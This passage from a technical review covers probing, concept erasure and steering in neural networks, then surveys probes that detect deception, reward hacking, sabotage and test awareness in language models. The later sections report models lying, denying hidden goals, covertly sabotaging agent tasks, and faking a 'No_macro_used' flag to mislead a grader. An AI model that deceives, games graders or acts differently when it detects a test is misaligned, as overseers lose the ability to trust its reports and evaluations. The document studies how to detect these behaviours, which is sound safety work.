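and the original probe now gives every input the same score. Researchers then run the rest of the network on h′. They often treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the concept, and no drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the concept usually remains readable after the deletion.

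Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first activation. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read y just as accurately from the second activation. The network's own accuracy falls sharply if later layers use the first activation, and doesn't change if they use the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network could perform its task without the concept.

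Jiang addresses this by fitting a new probe after the deletion. He trained small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even (parity), following the order of three shuffled objects, and counting how many brackets are open. After he deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 networks. The deletion still reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, and by at most 4.9 per cent on the other two.

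Researchers often divide each activation by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, and this routine step can distort the results further. To apply the probe's direction to the original activations, they have to divide its weights by the same standard deviations, which gives large weights to activations that hardly vary. In the language model Mamba-130M, activations varied no more along the resulting parity direction than along a random one. Deleting the parity direction reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent, which does not show whether the model uses parity.

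The choice between layers with equally accurate probes also affects the result. On the bracket task, probes were perfect at two to four consecutive layers. In small Mamba networks, the highest-scoring layer was sometimes layer 2, where deletion reduced performance by 12 to 14 per cent, and sometimes layer 3, where it had no effect. Jiang therefore uses the earliest layer that scores within half a percentage point of the best.

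### Erasing a concept step by step

If one deletion leaves the concept readable, researchers can continue until no linear probe finds it. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as iterative nullspace projection. A full test of use has these steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept to the layer's activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from all the activations.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and delete its direction too.
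4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.
5. Run the network with all these directions deleted, and measure its performance on its task.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions.

If the concept has more than two values, a probe has several directions, so each round deletes more than one. The random directions in step 6 are necessary because deleting a large part of a layer does damage regardless of what that part contains.

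### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations per token. They erased six grammatical or semantic properties in turn and measured how often BERT still predicted the word at each position. Before any erasure, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time, partly because the word itself was visible in the input.

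| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word prediction after erasure | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
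| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest case is the start of a phrase, which a probe identified with 85 per cent accuracy, 26 points better than always giving the most common answer. Erasing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Probes beat the same baseline by only seven points when identifying the type of name, but erasing that information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 11 points. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and erased the boundaries in its middle layers, its word predictions became slightly worse.

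Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task. But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The more directions they deleted for a property, the more damage the deletion did, which they acknowledge makes it hard to say which property matters most. For grammatical relations, erasure left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and random deletion did almost as much damage. The evidence is much stronger for parts of speech, where erasure did far more damage than random deletion.

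Erasing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to at least 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8 per cent. Erasing these relations had therefore removed other information too. This check is lenient, because the same retraining improved even the intact network by three to four points.

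Erasing the 12-tag version of parts of speech led BERT to replace "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. There are few conjunctions, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction narrows the choice considerably.

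### Erasure in networks that track parity and brackets

Jiang used the same method to revisit the tasks on which deleting one direction had done little. He expressed the damage as a share of what the network had to lose:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If chance is 50 per cent and accuracy falls from 98 to 64 per cent, the relative drop is 34/48, or 0.71. In nine of ten combinations of network type and task, erasing parity or the order of the objects from the small networks caused a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98. Deleting random directions caused a drop of at most 0.04. The near-zero results for a single direction had therefore been misleading.

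He then erased up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in two pretrained language models that he had trained further on the tasks:

| Model | Task | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Chance | Relative drop from erasure | From random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 54% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 64% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | Brackets | 42% | 9% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
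| Mamba-130M | Brackets | 49% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The contrast with random directions is very large for parity and smaller for brackets, particularly in Pythia. Probe accuracy fell to chance before the limit of 256 directions in only four of the 16 pretrained networks, so complete erasure might have done more damage. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

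In these experiments, the network is trained to output the concept itself. A network trained to output parity must encode it somewhere before the output, and Jiang mostly erased parity from layers at or near the end, so heavy damage is unsurprising. The results are good evidence that erasure can reveal a dependence that deleting one direction misses, but they don't show how often networks depend on intermediate concepts such as stripes.

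One small Mamba network is an exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of a new probe for parity to 51 per cent, close to chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Parity was no longer linearly readable at that layer, but the network could still recover it in some other way.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging layer

For the bracket task, Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of three pretrained models. In all three, the layer where deletion did the most damage came before the layer where the concept was most readable. Layers are numbered from 0, and the last column gives the average and standard deviation over four training runs.

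| Model | Number of layers | Most readable layer | Most damaging layer | Accuracy lost there, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

At Mamba's most readable layer, the deletion lowered performance by less than one point. Because Jiang deleted only one direction per layer, these figures measure how much the network depends on that direction rather than on the concept as a whole. If a late layer stores the bracket count along several directions, deleting one could have little effect. For Pythia-410M, the variation between runs is larger than the average drop, so it is uncertain exactly which layer is most affected by the deletion.

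The results for BERT suggest that incomplete deletion is not the only cause of the mismatch. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and erased the 12-tag version of parts of speech from one layer at a time, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes read these tags accurately only towards the last layers, so a researcher who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would have overlooked layer 3.

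### Steering along a concept direction

Erasure tests whether a network needs a concept. Steering tests whether adding the concept changes the answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size of the push. In the Othello network, editing the activations from "mine" to "yours" changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board, which is strong evidence that later layers use these directions. But *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) reports that a related intervention changed a probe's output far more than the network's own answers.

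Harada and Hamada asked Llama-3-8B which of five traits, such as extraversion, each of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire described. For each trait, they ranked the network's units by how selectively they responded to statements about it. To push the model towards a different trait, they raised the 30 per cent of units most selective for that trait to nearly their highest normal values, and lowered the 30 per cent most selective for the correct trait to nearly their lowest.

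When they did this at layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, the probe's answer switched to the intended trait more than 80 per cent of the time for some traits, but the model's own answer hardly ever did. Changing the selected units in every layer had more effect, but the model still gave the intended answer at most about half the time, and its answers often shifted towards extraversion instead. Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract the change.

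The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 60 statements and no comparison with randomly chosen units. But the gap between the two results shows why a steering test has to measure the network's own output. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction changes the probe's reading whether or not any later layer responds, and the same applies to steering along directions for traits such as deception.

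A layer's activations can also be enough to determine an answer even if no single direction in them is essential. Jiang ran Mamba-130M on pairs of inputs with different correct answers and copied the activations at one position from the first input to the second. At the second-to-last layer, this restored 97.5 per cent of the difference in the first answer's score on the parity task and 98.4 per cent on the bracket task. Deleting up to 32 of the directions along which that layer's activations varied most did little damage.

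### What interventions cannot show

Interventions can push activations outside the range the later layers normally receive. Suppose activations along the stripe direction usually range from 8 for plain pictures to 12 for striped ones. Deleting the direction sets them all to 0, a value no picture produces, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Setting them all to 10 would remove the same information and stay within the normal range. Elazar and colleagues warn that any change to the activations may reduce performance, whether or not it removes something the task requires.

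Comparing with random directions is only a partial safeguard, because a network may tolerate the loss of a random direction if its activations barely vary along it. Jiang therefore also deleted random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's. Deleting these caused almost no damage, so the amount of variation alone does not explain his results. However, he did not match the average value along each direction, and in the stripe example a value of 0 is abnormal because of the average.

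An intervention may also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Jiang cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of the activations altered the output as if a feature had changed, but through a dormant pathway. For example, a layer might have two activations. The first is 1 for striped pictures and −1 for plain ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every normal picture, but later layers would respond if it changed.

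Striped and plain pictures also differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1). A researcher moves a plain picture's activations from (−1, 0) along this diagonal until they are as far along it as a striped picture's, which gives (0, 1). The second activation has changed from 0 to 1, and this changes the answer. The network therefore appears to use stripes, even though stripes never affect its answer on normal pictures.

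Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear traces. No straight line could separate the four striped and plain pictures, so the best linear probe is already useless and the procedure stops before deleting anything, even though the next layer can still use the stripes. When Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one layer of BERT, later layers often recovered much of it. With the word visible, probes for the 12-tag version of parts of speech lost only 6 to 13 points after an erasure in one of the first seven layers. Ravfogel and colleagues later extended erasure to some nonlinear probes, but Jiang reports that protection against one kind of nonlinear probe did not transfer to another.

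If erasing a concept's directions doesn't hurt the network's performance, that is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the concept, unless nonlinear probes also fail to find it after the erasure. A drop in performance is better evidence that the network uses the concept, but the drop may come from removing a correlated feature. For example, if the probe for stripes partly tracks dry grass, erasing its directions also removes information about grass. Concept alignment has to be checked before the erasure, because the erasure only tests whatever the probe has found.

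### When activations count as a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any set of activations a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a stricter meaning, taken from the philosophy of cognitive science. A layer's activations represent a property in a given task if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
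- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

A successful probe is evidence only for the first criterion. Harding proposes testing the second by removing the information and checking whether the network does worse at the task, as amnesic probing does. The third matters because researchers often want to explain a network's mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

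Harding's test for misrepresentation corrects the activations instead of erasing the information. In the example, a researcher would change the activations to indicate that "waltzes" is a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then accepted the sentence, having represented "waltzes" as a verb would help explain why it had rejected the sentence before. If BERT still rejected the sentence, that explanation would lose support, even if a probe had clearly detected a verb.

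Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. Under the second criterion, the same activations can represent a property in one task but not in another. *Representation in large language models* objects that this dependence on the task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also leaves out the third criterion, arguing that whether a state is right or wrong does not by itself explain a success or failure.

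*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adapts the criteria to beliefs, which a language model would have to represent as true or false. It keeps requirements similar to Harding's first two, accuracy and use, and treats misrepresentation as redundant. It adds two requirements that have no general counterpart for grammatical properties. Coherence requires beliefs to fit together logically, and uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. A probe that rated both a statement and its negation as true would fail coherence, even if steering along its direction changed the model's answers.

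## Probes for deception, reward hacking and test awareness

Researchers now train probes for three concepts directly relevant to the safety of language models. Deception, in most of these studies, means stating something that the model represents as false. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend, such as copying the answers to hidden tests. Test awareness means distinguishing a test from ordinary use, which matters because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. The model's written output may not reveal any of the three.

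### A deception probe for Llama-3.3-70B

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when the cut-off was set to flag 1 per cent of chat unrelated to deception.

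Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence. Unrelated chat is also easy to distinguish from deception, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent on it is weak evidence of the rate for honest conversations on sensitive subjects.

The reported catch rate was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses at the same false positive rate. The error didn't affect the AUROC values, which depend on how the probe ranks responses and not on the cut-off.

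### Changes of dataset and style

A probe's ranking of responses can also fail. In a small independent test, a researcher ran the responses from the Llama-3.3-70B study through five models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out responses from that dataset, but 0.468 on other datasets. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance scored 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked the deceptive response below the honest one. They may have relied on format, since the role-play data are free dialogue and the underperformance data are multiple-choice answers. The small models had not written the responses themselves, so the test does not show that the original 70B probe fails in the same way.

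*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests how changes of style affect deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. On clean data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but their performance collapsed under eight changes of style. Training on varied styles raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Larger models had at first seemed harder to probe, but this pattern disappeared after the varied training. The activations therefore still contained the information about deception, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probes to find it.

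The same study found that a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more directions recovered the signal. The probes were probably not just measuring the model's uncertainty about its next token, because removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict changed AUROC by at most 0.004. Even with varied styles, probes failed to transfer between domains of deception. The study attributes this to different directions in different domains rather than to a poor choice of layer.

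*Rift* (2026) reports better transfer. Models differ in their number of activations, so a probe for one cannot run directly on another. *Rift* therefore describes each response by its cosine similarity to 48 anchor examples that all the models share. Probes trained on these 48 numbers worked across model families and across different ways of eliciting deception. Within a family, the average AUROC across prompt formats was 0.873. Some of the transfer between families depended on the structure and length of the prompts, but transfer between languages remained under a strict control for length.

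*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends a separate probe for each threat an organisation expects, rather than a single detector. According to *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, the instructions used to produce the training examples explain 70 per cent of a probe's performance, and matching them to a particular kind of deception improved accuracy by 20 per cent on average across ten scenarios. Using separate probes requires knowing in advance what kinds of deception to look for.

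### Selecting directions that transfer

If a probe fails on new data because it relies on surface features, restricting the directions it can use may help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes limited to a small subset of these components did nearly as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

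A researcher facing a new kind of deception does not know which subset of components will work. The study therefore had a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether they suggested a general contrast between honesty and deception. For concealed insider trading, using the components it rated highest closed 78 per cent of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data, but for deliberate underperformance it closed only 25 per cent. For example, if the ordinary probe scored 0.60 and the one trained on the test data scored 0.90 in both cases, using these components would raise the score to 0.83 for insider trading and 0.68 for underperformance.

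Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions before looking at any deception dataset. Their procedure for Llama 3.2-3B was:

1. Have the model answer ten questions in each of 16 roles: eight deceptive ones such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones such as a fact checker, and a default assistant.
2. Average the activations at layer 14 over each response, and then over all the responses in a role, to get one vector per role.
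3. Find the principal components of the 16 vectors.
4. Describe each response in an ordinary dataset by its position along the first three components, and train a logistic regression probe on these three numbers.

The first component separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones without using their labels. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the procedure for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and tested five datasets for each behaviour. For most pairs of datasets, probes trained on one worked better on the other when they used the three numbers instead of the full activations, though some probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

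Part of this gain may come from the probe's small size, which limits how much it can memorise. The test sets were also small, at 22 to 201 responses each, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain.

### Fine-tuned on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained honest and dishonest versions of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights. One copy of each model learned correct answers and another learned plausible wrong ones. A linear probe told the two copies' activations apart with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. In four of the five models, the AUROC reached 1.0 within the first three layers. Before this training, the best probes on the same answers scored between 0.725 and 0.838.

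A probe could also get near-perfect scores by recognising which network produced the activations, because the two sets come from different networks. To test this, Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. Probes also told these copies apart, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.0 from the first layer.

The direction that separated the control copies was almost perpendicular to the honesty direction, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. This evidence is weak because every pair of trained copies could have its own distinguishing direction. The directions for two pairs would then be largely unrelated, even if neither had anything to do with honesty.

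When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. In four of the five models, the same kind of probe had transferred almost perfectly to exam questions on other subjects. Zolfaghari attributes the failure to surface wording, but wording alone doesn't easily explain both results, because a question on a new subject differs more from the training questions than a paraphrase does.

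The study found a readable difference between the copies, but steering did not settle whether the direction affects the models' answers. Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest copies' activations and counted wrong answers to 60 questions at each of several strengths. The number of wrong answers mostly changed little and did not rise steadily with strength. At the higher strengths, many of the outputs that Zolfaghari inspected consisted of repeated words, so an increase in wrong answers could simply reflect damaged text.

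### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model is prompted to tell with lies that it has learned to tell through fine-tuning. For the first kind, they used about 5,000 responses to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

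For the second kind, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion weights to produce 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, which the probes did not use, it mentions both the assumption and the need to deny it.

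Cooney and colleagues tested a version of the probe from the Llama-3.3-70B study and a new follow-up probe. The follow-up probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". A third detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so 0.5 is chance. These are the medians:

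| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from the Llama-3.3-70B study | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers. Much of the failure therefore came from the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary instructions and did not suit the new conversations. A different cut-off could recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding it would require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

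They also gave the original Qwen models prompts describing the gender behaviour instead of fine-tuning them. The follow-up probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. The first probe stayed near chance even with prompts, so it seems to have generalised poorly to this behaviour from the start.

### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested how much deception probes could improve with more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including games that reward deception, pressure to lie and false accounts of what a tool returned. About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply can be honest or deceptive, so a "yes" is true in some transcripts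 and false in others, and a probe cannot infer the label from that word alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In 700 runs across 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it also had instructions to complete a harmful side task without telling the user. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores to remove the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both equally.

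The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions. In a second set of environments, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences are larger at a low false positive rate. When both methods flagged 1 per cent of harmless steps, a probe for agents based on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

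Hollinsworth and colleagues set these cut-offs on the test data. The comparison is fair because they treated the probes and monitors alike, but a cut-off chosen beforehand could give a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent. The monitors also had no access to the agents' written reasoning, so the results do not show that probes beat monitors that have it. Because the agents had instructions to sabotage their tasks, the tests do not cover sabotage that arises without instructions.

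Performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. The type of probe usually mattered less. On most of the larger models, a group of linear probes at several layers scored within 0.05 AUROC of a small transformer that read many layers and tokens. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the transformer scored 0.98.

The same training also helped with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the fine-tuned models from the UK study and one of their own, each trained to deny its goal. In some tests, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, so a monitor reading only the text could not tell them apart. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. However, its median of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 from comparing the probabilities a model gave to answering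 "yes" and "no" to a question about its honesty.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected false denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe's AUROC was only 0.75 and it caught 2 per cent of the denials. They suggest that the model does not represent itself as having the goal in that context. If so, a probe could miss a harmful goal when researchers test the model in a situation that does not activate it.

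### Reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. These rates reflect a broad definition, which includes reproducing a known solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction by taking the difference of means between simple artificial examples of code. To see what it represented, the researchers searched for internet texts that scored highly on it. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an image program that hid information in its output to pass a later test.

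Neither text resembles the code used to find the direction, which is evidence that the direction represents something broader than a coding pattern. But we can't tell from the highest-scoring texts alone how often honest work also gets a fairly high score. Goodfire says that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies linear classifiers to sparse autoencoder features and finds that signs of reward hacking often appear in the activations before they appear in the final output. Such probes could therefore be useful during a run, though the pattern over time differs between models and the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

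Using a probe during training creates a further problem, because training changes the outputs the probe has to classify. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), probes that averaged activations over a response or read only its last token were highly sensitive to length, so reward hacking easily went undetected as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to use and combines their scores, which they found robust to length. They trained one at each of five layers of a 36-layer model, chose the best layer using validation data, and set the cut-off to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

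### Probes for test awareness

Linear probes can often distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, but the two usually differ in format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations in test and deployment contexts. The researchers compared the probes with classifiers that used prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions that had similar statistics. These baselines can expose the simplest shortcuts, but benchmark questions have other distinctive features, such as lettered answers.

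*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from purpose by including both casually written test questions and ordinary requests written like benchmark questions. At every layer examined, standard probes classified more than 94 per cent of the benchmark-style ordinary requests as tests. Probes trained on paired data, in which format no longer predicted purpose, learned to distinguish the two purposes. Both kinds of probe classified every prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as ordinary use, even though researchers use those collections for safety tests. Either the probes failed to detect the model's awareness of being tested, or nothing in these prompts indicated a test.

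Another way to control for format is to match the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request, and the other refers to a benchmark or test. This removes many shortcuts but may introduce another, because the probe could detect the mention of testing in the prompt instead of the model's inference that it is being tested.

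*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares 35 open models. The best probe was typically just before the middle of the network, at a median depth of 46 per cent. In three of the models, the researchers added the test-awareness direction to the activations at one layer. Although the direction was easy to read, adding it changed an AUROC measuring the models' behaviour by at most 0.017. As with deleting single directions, this does not rule out that the models use the information elsewhere or in another form.

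### Reading activations as text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Unlike a concept probe, it doesn't need labels for a chosen concept. One copy of the model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation vector h into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from that text. Training makes the average of

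‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. The trained systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and penalised later changes that moved the verbaliser too far from its starting point. The resulting texts still contain many false details. For example, the verbaliser named a source for a passage about Korean historical records that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

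One test gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the text generated from its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript into text. A second language model judged whether any of these texts indicated test awareness. Its judgements agreed with those of two researchers on 97 per cent of 186 texts. Nobody can directly observe what the model being studied represents about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the method in three ways.

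First, they compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in the coding sessions was 4 per cent, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate only slightly above 5 per cent is weak evidence that an evaluation differs from real use.

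Second, they steered the model by adding or subtracting directions for test awareness at every layer. Adding them raised the measured awareness in all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it. Steering changes this measurement directly, as it would change a probe's reading, so the effect on what the model writes is more informative. In three evaluations where the unsteered model showed awareness, the more strongly they subtracted the directions, the less often the model mentioned being tested.

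Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a formal chemistry question became a request for help from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. This check changes the activations only through the prompt, so it avoids the problem with steering.

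Together, the checks are good evidence that the method responds to test awareness, but they do not establish how common that awareness is. The measure depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, and in the blackmail evaluation it detected less awareness than appeared in the model's written output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found reasoning about rewards. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a reusable piece of code) even though the task prohibited macros, then added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The texts from its activations described this line as a way to mislead a grader.

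Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler task to test whether such information affects the model's answers. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text generated from one token's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than random steering did. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so the result supports the claim that the model used information about the reward.

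Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also describe probing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of test awareness and deception.

### Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google has used probes in its products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The training data included attack requests, ordinary prompts and hard negatives such as questions about how a past data breach happened. It also included conversations that became malicious over several turns and similar ones that stayed harmless. Most of the probes were trained without long prompts, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens of mostly harmless code.

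Averaging scores over a long prompt hides a short attack. Suppose 100 attack tokens each score 10 and every other token scores −1. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. Taking the highest score instead gives 10 in both cases, but more tokens also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the cut-off, false alarms would occur in about 0.1 per cent of the short prompts and 59 per cent of the long ones.

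An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A maximum probe uses several separate scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. A rolling probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
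|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Rolling probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

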